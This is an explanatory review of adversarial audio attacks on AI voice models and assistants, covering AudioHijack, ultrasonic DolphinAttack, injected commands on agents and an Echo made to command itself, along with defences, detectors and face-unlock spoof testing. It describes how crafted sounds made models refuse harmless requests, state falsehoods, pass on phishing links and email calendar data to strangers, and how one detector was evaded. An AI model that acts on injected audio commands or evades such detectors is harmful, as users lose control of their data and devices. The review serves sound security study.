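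Some models posed a further problem because they convert sound into tokens, choosing the nearest entry from a fixed list. A slight change to the sound usually leaves the token unchanged, and a slightly larger one switches it abruptly, so the search has no gradient to follow. AudioHijack estimates one by treating the choice as a set of graded probabilities during the gradient calculation. This worked on most token-based models, but success rates on SpeechGPT were only 15% to 42%. SpeechGPT has 1,000 audio tokens, against more than 16,300 in the other two, and the team thinks this leaves too little room for fine adjustments. Coarse thermal cameras similarly blurred fine heat patterns.

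The last part of AudioHijack's method disguises the change as reverberation, because people are used to a little echo in recordings, while added noise tends to sound like electronic hiss. It reshapes the recording the way a room would and penalises departures from natural echo. The altered speech scored 3.16 on a computed estimate of speech quality with a maximum of about 4.5, compared with 2.23 for the better of two methods that add noise.

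Those scores do not quite establish that the change is imperceptible. The team compared its altered recordings with an echoing version of the original, so the scores do not measure the effect of the echo itself. The study also involved no human subjects, so no listeners checked whether the recordings sounded odd.

### What the 13 models did

Chen and colleagues tested six kinds of misbehaviour on 13 models. The altered audio could make a model claim it heard nothing, refuse a harmless request, state something false, pass on a phishing link, adopt a different persona or misuse a tool. The first two can look like fallback behaviour. An assistant that says it cannot hear the recording seems to be handling a bad input sensibly, and a tester who counts every refusal as safe would pass the device when the attack had worked.

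For the first five kinds of misbehaviour, the team tried each altered recording on 100 requests that the search had not used, for a total of 13,000 trials. Average success ranged from 84% to 94% across the five kinds, as judged by three other language models. The trials seem to come from about 130 altered recordings, one for each pairing of a model with a chosen response, so they are better evidence of how success varies across users' requests than across recordings.

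Only three of the models could call tools, and the team gave them web search, file download, calendar listing and email. An attack counted as successful only if the model made the call, used the right format and filled in the intended details. Average success rates ranged from 79% for a two-step task, in which the model listed calendar entries and emailed them to a stranger, to 96% for a web search. Both ends of the study's headline range of 79% to 96% therefore come from the tool tests on three models, and the figures for all 13 models fall within that range.

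The attack worked less often on longer recordings. When the team altered 15 seconds of a one-minute recording, the smallest model reported hearing nothing in 97% of trials. In a ten-minute recording the rate was 58%, but doubling the length of the altered part raised it to 89%. The team's hardware limited the tests to ten minutes, and many podcasts are much longer.

### The Microsoft and Mistral agents

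The team then sent altered audio files to three commercial voice agents through the programming interfaces that developers use. The team had computed the altered sounds on downloadable counterparts of two of the agents, Microsoft's Phi-4-Multimodal and Mistral's Voxtral Mini. The third, Mistral's Voxtral Small, has the same audio encoder (the part that turns sound into features) as Voxtral Mini but a different, much larger language model.

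| Misbehaviour | Microsoft Phi-4-Multimodal | Mistral Voxtral Mini | Mistral Voxtral Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims to hear nothing | 88% | 97% | 57% |
| Refuses a harmless request | 98% | 93% | 65% |
| States something false | 83% | 55% | 37% |
| Passes on a phishing link | 67% | 52% | 14% |
| Adopts another persona | 53% | 71% | 55% |
| Misuses a tool | 58% | 65% | 41% |

The simple average of the six rates is a little under 75% for each of the first two agents and 45% for Voxtral Small. The phishing rate fell most with the move to a different model, presumably because a link works only if every character is right.

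For each misbehaviour, the team selected 50 trials that had already succeeded on a local model. The percentages therefore show how often an attack that worked locally also worked on the hosted models, and a fresh attempt would probably succeed less often. The team also supplied its own tool definitions and used placeholder addresses. The tests show that the hosted models would issue a harmful call, which is serious, but no real user's calendar was at risk.

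### The claim about smart speakers

The Independent's *Inaudible background sounds in videos could be used to hack smart speakers* (2026) describes the targets as "audio-based AI models like smart speakers". Christian's *Hackers Find That Inaudible Sounds Hidden in Podcasts or Random Videos* goes further. It imagines a background video that hijacks the listener's smart speaker or phone and gains access to their bank account, and says the researchers have shown this to be possible. The OECD's *Researchers Demonstrate Inaudible Audio Attacks That Hijack AI Voice Assistants* (2026), an AI-generated summary on a monitoring site, repeats the point about smart speakers.

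The study does not support this, because Chen and colleagues tested no smart speaker or phone and report no experiment in which they played the sound aloud to a microphone. They list the lack of tests on integrated platforms and devices as a limitation, and The Independent does quote their call for tests on real devices. The difference between feeding in a file and playing the sound aloud is large. In *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World* (Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues, 2026), noise computed without accounting for room acoustics never worked when a laptop played it to a phone.

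"Inaudible" is also misleading, because the recording is ordinary audible sound with a disguised change, not ultrasound. Christian does mention that the attackers needed the model's full parameters, which is an important condition. None of the four production systems in *Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen* was among the 13 models.

Altered sound could still realistically reach consumer devices without a loudspeaker. A phone owner may ask an assistant to summarise a downloaded recording, or an agent may fetch a video by itself. The model then receives the sound as a file, as it did in the experiments. The press would have had better evidence for a warning about what people upload.

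### Background noise and ordinary speech

Sadasivan and colleagues tested a simpler case in which the model received only noise, with no user speech or written request. They computed noises lasting two or four seconds to make Qwen2-Audio, an open model from Alibaba, output a wake phrase by itself or followed by a command to delete calendar entries or send money. Each of the 12 noises worked in all ten attempts. An attempt counted as a success if the model wrote the exact words, but the model had no calendar or bank account to act on. The team acknowledges that the test also left out wake-word detectors and password checks.

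A second experiment used noise to spoil the transcription of genuine speech. The team searched for noise that pushed the audio encoder's features as far as possible from those for the clean recording, without targeting a particular output. They added the noise to 2,000 short speech clips and compared it with random noise of similar strength, a control like the blank board in the light-bulb experiment on thermal cameras.

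At the quieter of two levels, the word error rate was 28% with computed noise and 21% with random noise, so most of the damage came from the mere presence of noise. At ten times the amplitude, random noise still gave 21%, while computed noise gave 55%. The team also measured how often the model's uncertainty about its transcript exceeded the level seen in 99% of clean clips. This happened in 63% of clips with the louder computed noise and 17% with random noise. Uncertainty this high could in principle trigger a fallback, such as asking the user to repeat the request, but more than a third of the clips with the louder computed noise would not have triggered it.

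A tester can also alter a recording without computation, by splicing in ordinary sounds or speech. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Audio Language Models to Audio Injection* (Hou, He and colleagues, 2025) compared five models this way. In one test, the testers inserted a spoken question into a recording, and the user typed a different question about that recording. GPT-4o's audio preview answered the spoken question instead of the typed one in 97% of cases, Qwen2-Audio in 90%, SALMONN in 52%, Qwen-omni-turbo in 8% and Phi-4-Multimodal in 6%.

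Phi-4's result contrasts with AudioHijack, which made the same model misuse tools in 78% to 92% of trials. The tasks were different, so the percentages are not directly comparable. Still, a model that ignores a stranger's voice in a recording may have little protection against a sound computed to manipulate it.

No model did well on everything. The five models resisted misleading background sounds in only 10% to 64% of cases. The study describes Phi-4 as robust to these sounds, but its results list a rate of 19%. Some of the failures are debatable. In one example, the testers added the sound of a flushing toilet to a conversation and asked where the conversation was taking place. The model answered "bathroom" instead of "office", which seems a reasonable inference from the audio.

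Other tests inserted sexist remarks before questions about a speaker's competence, or told the model that a poor recording was the standard for a top score. The remarks had almost no effect on GPT-4o, although it had done poorly with the inserted question. Hou and colleagues found that models better at following instructions tended to be easier to mislead, while those with stronger safety training were harder. Both patterns are plausible, but five models are too few to establish either. Most of the speech was synthetic, and the study included no sounds computed from gradients.

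Hostile instructions can be less effective as plain speech than as text. *Render Before Reading* (2026) describes a defence that converts untrusted text into speech before the model receives it. The attack success rate fell from 27.3% to 1.3% for GPT-Audio mini and from 50.5% to 15.8% for Qwen3.5 Omni plus. GPT-Audio mini also became somewhat worse at its intended task. The paper stops short of recommending the method because speech synthesis adds delay and cost.

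### Moving an attack to another model

Most products keep their models private, so testing them this way often depends on whether a sound computed on one model works on another. Results for speech recognisers suggest that this depends heavily on how similar the models are. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) computed sounds on a small version of Whisper, OpenAI's open recogniser, and tried them on smaller and larger versions. Existing attacks transferred only moderately or weakened sharply when the target had defences. Most of these attacks barely changed the error rate of two recognisers with a different design. A new attack that changes the sound's features and then rebuilds the audio transferred best within the Whisper family.

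Hou and colleagues cite a similar gap from a 2024 study of speech-and-text models, in which attacks succeeded 90% of the time with white-box access and 10% without it. The Voxtral Small result is much better for the attacker, and the shared encoder is a likely reason. Encoders are expensive to train, so developers reuse them. For example, Qwen2-Audio contains the encoder from Whisper's large version. *Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder* (2025) describes an attack computed without the language model.

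The strongest evidence for this risk comes from *Concept-Based Adversarial Audio* (2026), which studied CLAP, a family of models that match sounds with written descriptions. The study computed sounds using public versions of CLAP and tested them on unseen systems that depend on those versions. In a test where a person searches a sound collection by typing a description, the attacker's sound reached the top ten results in 52.0% of attempts, compared with 6.1% and 3.8% for two older methods. In other examples, altered clips produced captions describing a siren or gunfire, which would be phantom detections in a home alarm that listens for danger. The attacks still worked after the study retrained five copies of CLAP on new data.

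Keeping a model private may therefore protect it less than its owner expects if one of its parts is public, so a list of reused components would help third-party assessors even where the maker will not share the model itself.

### Defences

Warning the model in the prompt was the easiest defence to try, but it did not help much. Chen and colleagues added an explanation and an example of audio prompt injection to the prompt. The attacks' success rate fell by less than seven percentage points for four of the six misbehaviours, and by more for the other two, refusals and phishing.

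Hou and colleagues tried written instructions as a defence against their plainer attacks, with mixed results. SALMONN's resistance to the inserted question rose from 48% to 75%, while GPT-4o's went from 3% to 5%. For misleading background sounds, the instruction told the model to ask for clarification if the audio was unclear, which is one of the few attempts in these studies to bring about a fallback. Resistance changed by between −2 and +5 percentage points, and the study does not report how often the models asked.

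AudioHijack also tested having the model review its own answers for signs of outside instructions. The review caught 28% of attacks and wrongly flagged 4% of normal answers. At that rate, a household making 20 normal requests a day would average almost one false flag a day. The review almost never caught attacks that made the model wrongly refuse a request or claim it could not hear, since those answers look like normal caution.

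Another detector hid part of the audio from the model and measured how much the output changed. When set so that both error rates were equal, it missed 21% to 36% of attacks and flagged the same share of genuine inputs, far too many for daily use. A detector that looked for changes after filtering or resampling the sound did worse.

The best detector examined the model's attention, which the attack has to distort to work. It found 93% of attacks, and 98% of its alarms were correct. When the team weakened the attack's attention term to evade the detector, detection dropped to 69%, while the attack's success rate fell by no more than ten percentage points. This check requires access to the model's internals, so manufacturers can run it but owners can't.

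Processing the sound before the model receives it is more practical. Sadasivan and colleagues passed one of their noise files through EnCodec, a neural network that compresses audio. The attack never worked at four of the five quality levels, and it failed half the time at the highest. Mild changes to the sampling rate did not affect the attack, and it still worked 70% of the time after noise reduction at full strength. The team expects that an attacker who knew about the compression could design around it. The study does not report how well the model understood genuine speech after compression, which a manufacturer would need to know.

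None of these tests included a safeguard outside the model, such as requiring the owner to approve every outgoing email. In a response quoted by Christian, Microsoft noted that developers can add further layers of protection around the model. One result suggests that such a safeguard is worth testing. In the two-step calendar attack, Voxtral-Mini often asked the user to confirm before it sent the email, although the team had not designed this as a defence. The attack succeeded 59% of the time on that model, compared with 83% and 95% on the other two.

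## Trials on voice assistants: sound played in a room

Chen and colleagues gave the models their altered AudioHijack recordings as files. To affect a smart speaker, the same sound would have to leave a loudspeaker, cross a room and pass through the device's microphone and filters before reaching a model. Most of these steps tend to damage a carefully computed sound, but the microphone can also help an attacker because it can turn inaudible ultrasound into speech.

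### What a room does to a crafted sound

A loudspeaker reproduces some frequencies more strongly than others, and a small one barely produces deep bass. In open space, sound loses about 6 decibels each time the distance doubles. Indoors it also bounces off walls, floors and furniture, so the microphone picks up the direct sound followed by a string of fading copies. Engineers write the result as

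y = h ∗ (x + δ) + n

where x and δ are the recording and the tester's change, as before, and n is the noise in the room. The impulse response h is what the microphone would record if the loudspeaker gave a single click. The symbol ∗ means that every number in the recording sets off its own copy of that response, and all the copies add up.

A reflection that travels 1.7 metres further than the direct sound arrives about 5 milliseconds later, which is 80 samples in a recording with 16,000 samples per second. Carlini and Wagner's altered files depended on the exact values of those samples, so an overlapping copy of the sound that is 80 samples late can stop the alteration from working. The background noise of an ordinary room can also mask changes as quiet as theirs.

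In *A Practical Survey on Emerging Threats from AI-driven Voice Attacks*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2023) describe two partial remedies for the attacker: keeping the change to the audio within a limited band of frequencies, and allowing for simulated echoes when computing it. They note that success still varies between environments.

Playback can also cause errors without any attack, so a tester needs to play the unaltered recording the same way, as a control. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* includes this control. The researchers played 100 English utterances by three people through a loudspeaker, re-recorded them with smartphones and sent the results to a speech recogniser. The word error rate (wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken) was 7.45% for the unaltered speech and 78.23% for the altered speech, so the alteration accounted for about 71 percentage points.

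This attack probably survived because it rebuilds the whole recording from altered features instead of adding a faint sound to the voice. Rebuilding alone does little harm, since the same procedure without the attack term gave an error rate of only 6.6% in a test with files. People also understood the altered speech well, transcribing it by ear with an error rate of 5.47%.

The attack only had to spoil the transcript, which is much easier than producing a chosen command. The phone faced the loudspeaker, the volume stayed fixed and all the recordings took place indoors. The phones only recorded the sound, so the tests did not show whether a voice assistant would have rejected it.

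*Concept-Based Adversarial Audio* tests a harder attack, in which the attacker chooses the result, using environmental sounds instead of speech. The researchers played altered sounds through a small loudspeaker on a noisy Hollywood street and inside a car, and recorded them with an iPhone. Audio Flamingo 2, a research model, then gave the label the attacker wanted in 18% to 19% of cases, compared with 1.25% to 11.8% for a more conventional method. Even without an attack, the model correctly identified only 40% to 49% of unaltered sounds supplied as files. The researchers had also switched off the iPhone's AI sound processing, an obstacle that an attack on a real product might face.

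### Why a microphone can hear ultrasound

A microphone's slightly curved response, which can turn two ultrasonic tones into an audible one, can also recover a whole sentence. The attacker uses the speech s(t) to vary the loudness of a single ultrasonic tone, the carrier, much as an AM radio station does with radio waves. If f is the carrier's frequency and m sets how strongly the speech varies its loudness, the sound and its square are

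x = [1 + m·s(t)] · cos(2πft)

x² = ½[1 + m·s(t)]² + ½[1 + m·s(t)]² · cos(4πft)

½[1 + m·s(t)]² = ½ + m·s(t) + ½m²·s(t)²

The middle term of the last line, m·s(t), is a copy of the original speech at its audible frequencies. The term after it is distortion. The microphone's filter removes everything multiplied by cos(4πft), because it lies around twice the carrier's frequency.

*DolphinAtack* (2017), which introduced the attack usually spelled DolphinAttack, explains why that filter does not also stop the speech. The filter removes ultrasound, but the squaring happens earlier, in the microphone element and its amplifier. When the signal reaches the filter, the speech is already at frequencies the filter has to let through.

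Squaring the signal also limits the range. Doubling the distance halves the strength of the ultrasound, which cuts the recovered speech to a quarter, a loss of 12 decibels compared with 6 for ordinary speech. Air absorbs ultrasound more than it absorbs ordinary speech. According to the survey *Privacy-preserving and Privacy-attacking Approaches for Speech and Audio* (2023), DolphinAttack worked at up to about 175 centimetres. *Inaudible Voice Commands* (2017) reports success rates of 100% on an Android phone at three metres and 80% on an Amazon Echo at two. The review by Xiao and colleagues mentions demonstrations at about 20 metres.

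A repair has to stop the ultrasound before the squaring happens. Ning, Wang and Tang (2025), in *MetaGuardian*, point out that adding an electronic filter is difficult because microphones usually come as closed chips and their circuits vary widely between products. They instead 3D-printed a small resin cover with cavities that absorb sound near the frequency

f₀ = v / 4(h + r)

where v is the speed of sound, h is the cavity's depth and r is the radius of its neck. If h and r add up to 4 millimetres, the cavity absorbs best at about 21 kilohertz. One cavity covers a band of only one or two kilohertz, so blocking everything from 16 to 40 kilohertz would take about 13 of them. The team managed it with three, placed so close together that each widens the others' range.

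Ning and colleagues tested the cover on nine commercial devices and report that it consistently stopped three ultrasonic attacks at the distances earlier studies had found practical. The cover needs no power, and owners can use it without the manufacturer's cooperation. The need for such a cover in 2025 suggests that manufacturers had not fixed the hardware weakness eight years after it was published.

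### Six techniques and five assistants

Wang and colleagues tested published attacks on five consumer products: Apple's Siri, Samsung's Bixby, Microsoft's Cortana, a Google Home and an Amazon Echo. The six techniques, none of which used ultrasound, were cloned voices, fake wake words, distorted speech, adversarial examples, short bursts of sound added to a user's live speech, and backdoors, which an attacker plants while the owner is registering a voice.

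For several attacks, the team first sent the sounds as files to the speech recognition services that Google, Amazon and Microsoft sell to developers, then played them aloud to the assistants. The table shows how many of ten attempts succeeded for four of these attacks. The first two distort speech until it is hard for people to understand. Devil's Whisper hides a command in music, and SMACK changes the rhythm and intonation of clear speech so that a recogniser mistakes it for a similar-sounding phrase.

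| Attack | Google, file | Amazon, file | Microsoft, file | Google Home | Echo | Siri | Bixby | Cortana |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech rebuilt as noise | 9 | 9 | 10 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Speech with short stretches reversed | 9 | 8 | 10 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Devil's Whisper | 10 | 2 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SMACK | 8 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

In total, 86 of 120 attempts (72%) worked when the audio was supplied as a file, and 19 of 200 (under 10%) worked when it was played over the air. The room does not account for all of the difference, because an assistant may use a different recogniser from the one its maker sells to developers, and it must first detect its wake word. With only ten attempts per cell, an attack that failed every time could still have a true success rate of up to about 26%.

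The result for Devil's Whisper is more informative because the team added a control, a clearly spoken command mixed into the same music at the same strength and played aloud. The recognisers identified the command in every recording, so neither the music nor the playback was enough to hide it. Wang and colleagues suspect that the products' processing removes the faint computed pattern.

Siri and Bixby also resisted the attacks because they respond poorly to noisy speech. With speech only 5 decibels louder than the noise, Siri responded to 20% of genuine wake-up commands, Bixby to none and Google's assistant to 70%. One attack on the voice check needed noise about as loud as the speech, so Siri and Bixby would probably have ignored it even if it had imitated the owner perfectly. However, an owner may also get no response when an extractor fan is on.

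The assistants did worse against sounds that resemble ordinary speech. The three most effective fake wake words activated the Echo, Google Home and Siri in 80% to 100% of attempts and Bixby in 70% to 80%, although a person nearby might also have mistaken them for the real wake words. Every voice-cloning method the team tried fooled an open research program that checks who is speaking. Quickly made clones never activated Siri or Bixby. The best method needs more than 20 recordings of the owner, and at least half of its clones still failed. Alexa did not check the speaker's voice before waking, so an attacker did not need a clone to activate it.

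The team tested Void, a separate detector meant to distinguish a live voice from a loudspeaker. It let through 26% of simple replays and 20% of the SMACK recordings. It also wrongly rejected 23% of live speech, which is a high rate for a device that people talk to every day.

Wang and colleagues conclude that commercial assistants were more resistant than the literature had implied. Their evidence supports this fairly well for faint computed sounds, but less well for fake wake words and cloned voices, which had some success on every or nearly every assistant. Their evidence does not cover ultrasound.

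### An Echo that gives itself commands

Esposito (2023), in *Analysing and Preventing Self-Issued Voice Commands*, avoided most of the losses from sending sound across a room by making an Amazon Echo Dot play a recorded command through its own loudspeaker. The Echo picked up the command with its own microphones and carried it out. An attacker could start the recording over Bluetooth after briefly getting near the device, or remotely if the owner opened a malicious radio app.

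The main test used seven commands in ten synthetic voices, with the Echo in an open space, against a wall or in a small space with objects around it. With the best voice, a command to switch off a light worked 4 times out of 10 in the open space, 8 by the wall and 9 in the small space. Reflections helped because they sent more of the plain speech back to the microphones, although they spoil finely computed changes to audio.

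Longer commands often failed, and dialling a phone number never worked, because the Echo lowers its volume when it detects its wake word. Esposito then found a second flaw that kept the volume up. With the same voice, the score for dialling rose to between 4 and 10, depending on the Echo's position.

Computed commands hidden in music did much worse. Even in the small space, at most 16% of them woke the Echo in any test, and at most 2% made it carry out the full command. This fits the results for Devil's Whisper, which Esposito used to generate these sounds.

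The Echo also stopped recognising some voices after hearing them too often in a short time, then recognised them again after a few minutes. Esposito thinks this is a defence against replayed recordings. The behaviour also affects test design, because ten attempts in quick succession are not fully independent and may make a device look safer than it is.

Esposito then placed a test Echo in three Italian households, with two participants in each. Pairing a device took about 25 seconds and nobody noticed. In all three homes, the paired device could later make the Echo obey commands from outside, through one or two walls. The Bluetooth signal passed through the walls and the Echo itself played the commands, so distance did not weaken the speech as it would have from a loudspeaker outside. Everyone in the same room as the Echo heard the commands, but nobody in a non-adjacent room did.

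In tests on Esposito's own accounts with the volume flaw active, the self-issued commands controlled lights in 14 of 15 attempts, made phone calls in 11 of 15, bought items in five of five and changed a calendar in eight of nine. The Echo asked for confirmation before calls and purchases, but the recording could answer "yes". Spoken confirmation is therefore a weak fallback when the attacker can reply through the same loudspeaker.

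Another test used a malicious app that posed as Alexa and relayed answers from the real one. It captured all 41 requests from the six participants. All six noticed slow or wrong answers, but five blamed an ordinary fault and carried on, while one switched the device off.

Esposito reported the flaws to Amazon in January 2021. Amazon rated them as medium severity and, between December 2021 and January 2022, blocked the demonstrated radio route and fixed the flaw that let the malicious app stay open silently. In describing these fixes, Esposito does not mention the Bluetooth route. NIST later rated the self-command flaw 9.8 out of 10 for severity, which counts as critical. The two ratings are hard to reconcile, although an attacker needed brief access to the home or some help from the owner.

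Rejecting all synthetic speech would stop most of these recordings, but Esposito points out that some disabled people use synthetic voices to control their devices. A better rule would reject speech that comes from the device's own loudspeaker and accept other synthetic voices.

### Commands played while the user is talking

Newer assistants can carry out long tasks across several apps, and their microphones stay open during a conversation. *Piggybacking on Perception* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines attacks in which an outsider plays a command while the user is already talking to the assistant. The attacker then needs no wake word and has no access to the model's internals.

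The team prepared 2,160 attack recordings for eight everyday settings, such as home control and banking. They used ten methods, including ultrasound, distorted speech and plain speech in a foreign language or a dialect. They mixed these recordings with a user's request and gave the result to 11 agents in a sandbox, where the agents could call simulated tools but not affect anything real. Another language model helped judge whether each agent had followed the user or the attacker.

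The attacks succeeded 49.37% of the time on average. The rate was highest for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, at 69.10%, and lowest for Google's smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, at 26.95%. The smaller model was not necessarily safer, as it completed only 42% of ordinary requests when there was no attack, compared with 93% for Gemini 3 Pro. Liu and colleagues suggest that models that process audio better are also better at detecting an attacker's words. This seems plausible, but a capable model can apparently be much less vulnerable than Gemini 3 Pro, as Alibaba's Qwen3-Omni-Flash completed 93.5% of ordinary requests and followed the attacker in only 45.10% of cases.

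Success varied even more with the method of attack, averaging 81.55% for DolphinAttack, 72.36% for foreign speech and only 5.77% for whispering. It also varied with the wording before the command, with averages from about 20% to 61% across six kinds of introduction.

The figure for DolphinAttack needs some caution because mixing files skips the microphone, which turns the ultrasound into speech. Its success in the sandbox therefore depends on how well the prepared files imitated a real microphone's output. The attacks also reduced the average share of users' requests that the agents completed from 76% to 25%, so many users would at least notice that their own task had not been done.

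The team also played attacks in a room. With the source half a metre from the device, average success fell from 69% directly in front to 28% at a right angle. Ultrasonic attacks lost more effectiveness with distance than the others, as expected from the squared term. Foreign speech worked better at a distance, succeeding in 10 of 12 single trials on three models at two to five metres.

### The Doubao phone

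The trial most relevant to consumers used a Doubao AI smartphone, a commercial phone whose assistant can operate other apps. Twenty volunteers asked the assistant to check the weather and plan a route while the researchers injected a second command. The volunteers came from the researchers' laboratory, were between 20 and 40 years old and had all passed a hearing test. They did not know when or how an attack would occur. Each volunteer completed ten trials for each of three groups of attacks, which gave 600 judgements. The sessions took place both indoors and outdoors.

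The inaudible attacks made the phone carry out the injected command in about 60% of trials (roughly 120 of 200). Few volunteers noticed anything odd, and few understood the command. Distorted speech also had a high success rate, but people often noticed the noise. With foreign speech or dialect, they tended to hear a voice but not understand the command. Liu and colleagues give no exact rates for these last two types of attack in their text.

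A success rate of 60% on a retail phone is serious, particularly because the user was speaking at the same time. In one demonstration, the assistant turned on live location sharing in a map app and texted the link to the attacker. Unlike the sandbox tests, this demonstration covered every step from the false sound to the harmful action.

Twenty people are a reasonable start for judging whether people notice an attack, but they all used the same model of phone, so the 60% is weak evidence about other products. The written account does not give the distance between the phone and the ultrasonic loudspeaker. It also describes no trials without an injected command, which would have shown how often volunteers report something odd when nothing has happened. The team told Doubao about the findings before publication but does not say whether the company confirmed or fixed the problem.

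### Separating the voices

Liu and colleagues propose a defence that works on the sound before the assistant acts on it. A first model splits the recording into two tracks, ideally the user's voice and whatever else was audible. If the second track is loud enough to matter, another model converts each track into a list of numbers that describes the speaker's voice. The defence then compares the two lists, a and b, using their cosine similarity:

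similarity = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

A value near 1 means the voices are alike. If the value falls below a threshold, which varies with the loudness of the second track, the defence treats the tracks as coming from different speakers. Finally, a speech recogniser checks whether the second track contains meaningful words and not just laughter or a cough. The defence blocks only requests that meet all three thresholds for suspicion.

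In the best case, this detected 96% of attacks. Across the ten attack methods, the defence reduced the average success rate from 49.4% to 13.9%. The rate for near-ultrasonic attacks fell from 70.55% to 2.32%, but DolphinAttack still succeeded 33.95% of the time and foreign speech 29%. Two warnings added to the model's instructions worked less well, presumably because the model had already received the mixed sound.

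The false trips depended heavily on the surroundings. The team mixed 200 harmless requests with each of six background recordings.

| Background | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|
| Railway or bus station | 0% |
| Street traffic | 0.5% |
| Bus | 1% |
| Park | 1.5% |
| Cafeteria | 14% |
| Office meeting | 35% |

A family kitchen at dinner time is probably more like the meeting than the park. The defence keeps no record of the owner's voice, which is convenient for guests, but it therefore cannot tell an attacker from a relative who happens to be talking. After blocking a request, the device could ask "Did you ask for this?", although this would inconvenience the user.

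Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a clone or recording of the user's own voice could defeat the comparison. The design also seems to assume that the two voices overlap. If the attacker waited until the user stopped speaking, or used an Echo's own loudspeaker in an empty room, there might be no second voice to compare. The team says the defence also worked on the Doubao phone, but the detailed success rates are for the benchmark.

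### Why the 2023 and 2026 results differ

Part of the difference arises because some results come from audio files and others from sound played aloud. The 69.10% for Gemini 3 Pro comes from files, as do the 86 successes in 120 attempts that Wang and colleagues recorded with developer services. Their 19 successes in 200 attempts over the air are better compared with the success rate of about 60% on the Doubao phone, which is still much higher.

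Differences in the test conditions explain some of it. Wang and colleagues had to wake an assistant first, and their attack often failed at this step. With one type of distorted speech, the recognisers correctly transcribed longer commands but none of the wake words, probably because a long phrase gives more context for guessing unclear words. The Doubao assistant was already listening, so the attacker did not have to wake it. Any check on the speaker's voice at the start of a conversation would also have come too early to stop the attack.

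The 60% is also for a different kind of attack, inaudible sound, which the 2023 tests did not include. Ultrasound had already worked on an Android phone and an Echo in 2017, so the Doubao result may owe more to an old weakness in microphones than to anything new in the model. The other trials fit this explanation. Clear synthetic speech worked well on the Echo and foreign speech worked across a room, but faint patterns hidden in music nearly always failed. A sound seems much more likely to work if it is ordinary speech by the time it reaches the recogniser.

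False commands probably have worse consequences with newer models, because an assistant that can operate a map app and send messages can do more harm than one that sets timers. It is less clear whether newer models are also easier to fool, because neither team played the same sounds to an old and a new assistant under the same conditions, and the results for Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Omni-Flash conflict.

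The tests by Wang and colleagues and by Esposito predate Alexa+ and Gemini for Home, the versions of Amazon's and Google's home assistants that use large language models. Liu and colleagues say that smart speakers, AI glasses and other phones need testing before anyone generalises from their results. Alexa+ would be particularly useful to test because Amazon offers it on many existing Echo speakers, so a tester could keep the same microphone, room and sounds and change only the assistant. This would show how much the model affects the results.

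## Product tests of cameras: face unlock and person detection

Face unlock has been tested far more consistently than voice assistants, whose published trials each cover a few devices and seldom use the same sounds. Since about 2019, consumer organisations have tested several hundred phones by holding a printed photograph of the owner in front of each one and recording whether it unlocked. Google, which develops Android, also has a procedure for measuring how often spoofs succeed, and the result helps determine what a face lock may be used for.

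A face lock has to check both whose face is in front of it and whether the face is real. Matching compares the image with data stored when the owner registered their face, while a liveness check looks for signs that the image shows a living person. A good photograph of the owner should pass matching, so the defence depends on the liveness check or on a sensor that measures depth. Apple's Face ID, for example, projects thousands of invisible dots to map the shape of the face, which a flat sheet of paper does not match. Many Android phones have only an ordinary front camera, without a depth sensor.

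### Android's spoof test

Makers of biometric locks have long measured the false acceptance rate (how often the lock opens for a random stranger) and the false rejection rate (how often it refuses its owner). Google (2018) argued that neither rate measures how well a lock resists deliberate attempts to fool it, and therefore added the spoof acceptance rate (SAR), the share of these attempts that succeed.

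The Android Open Source Project's *Measure biometric unlock security* describes a face unlock test that covers printed photographs, photographs and videos on a screen, and 3D-printed masks. Each spoof must be good enough to open the lock if the liveness check were switched off. Otherwise, a blurred photograph that fails at the matching stage would make the liveness check look better than it is.

The tester first looks for the spoof's most effective position by trying it at many angles to the phone, and also varies the lighting and the people enrolled. This step is called calibration. It matters because an attacker would use whatever works best, and an average over all positions would understate the risk. The tester then makes at least ten attempts from the best position on each of at least ten enrolled faces. With E faces, U attempts per face and Sᵢ successes on face i,

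SAR = (S₁ + S₂ + … + S_E) / (U × E) × 100%

The SAR excludes attempts in which the phone cannot capture enough of the image to try a match. If a tester presents a photograph 100 times, and the phone gets no usable image 40 times and unlocks 14 times, the SAR is 14 out of 60, or 23%, not 14%.

The procedure calls for testing the finished device where possible, because a model can behave differently on other hardware. It mainly tests copies of the owner's face. It does not cover patterns of light or computed images that might unlock many people's phones, although it states that such attacks may become possible. A low SAR is therefore weak evidence that a device resists adversarial examples.

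### The three classes

The Android Open Source Project's current rules, for Android 17, sort biometric locks into three classes, which Google used to call Strong, Weak and Convenience. They set separate limits for two levels of spoof, A and B. Level B presumably covers spoofs that take more skill to make.

| Class | Highest overall SAR | Limit for Level A spoofs | Limit for Level B spoofs | What the lock may do |
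|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7% | 7% | 20% | Unlock the phone, sign in to apps, release encryption keys to apps |
| 2 | 20% | 20% | 30% | Unlock the phone, sign in to apps |
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 40% | Unlock the phone |

No single type of spoof may succeed more than 40% of the time in any class. This cap is needed because an overall rate can hide a weak spot. If a laboratory tests four types equally often, and one works 28% of the time while the others never work, the overall SAR is 7%. That lock could still qualify for Class 3, depending on how the types fall into the two levels. The rules strongly recommend, but do not require, keeping every type below the class's overall limit.

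The class also depends on how well the phone protects the biometric data and the software that processes it, so a lock that resists spoofs well can still end up in Class 1.

The limits look less strict when a thief has several tries. Class 1 and Class 2 locks must require a PIN or another stronger check after three failures. If the tries were independent, a thief with three tries would open a lock about 49% of the time at a SAR of 20%, and about 66% of the time at a SAR of 30%. Real tries with the same photograph are probably not independent, so the risk would be much higher than this for some owners and much lower for others.

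Some in the biometrics industry consider even the 7% limit too lax. Biometric Update's *Biometrics pros school Google on Android PAD specs* (PAD, or presentation attack detection, means catching spoofs) reports calls for a limit nearer 1%, and a FaceTec executive called the Class 3 requirement "laughably bad". The critics sell biometric products, so they have an interest in the argument. But they are right that a buyer cannot tell from the class whether a lock accepts 7% of spoofs or almost none.

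### What 100 attempts can show

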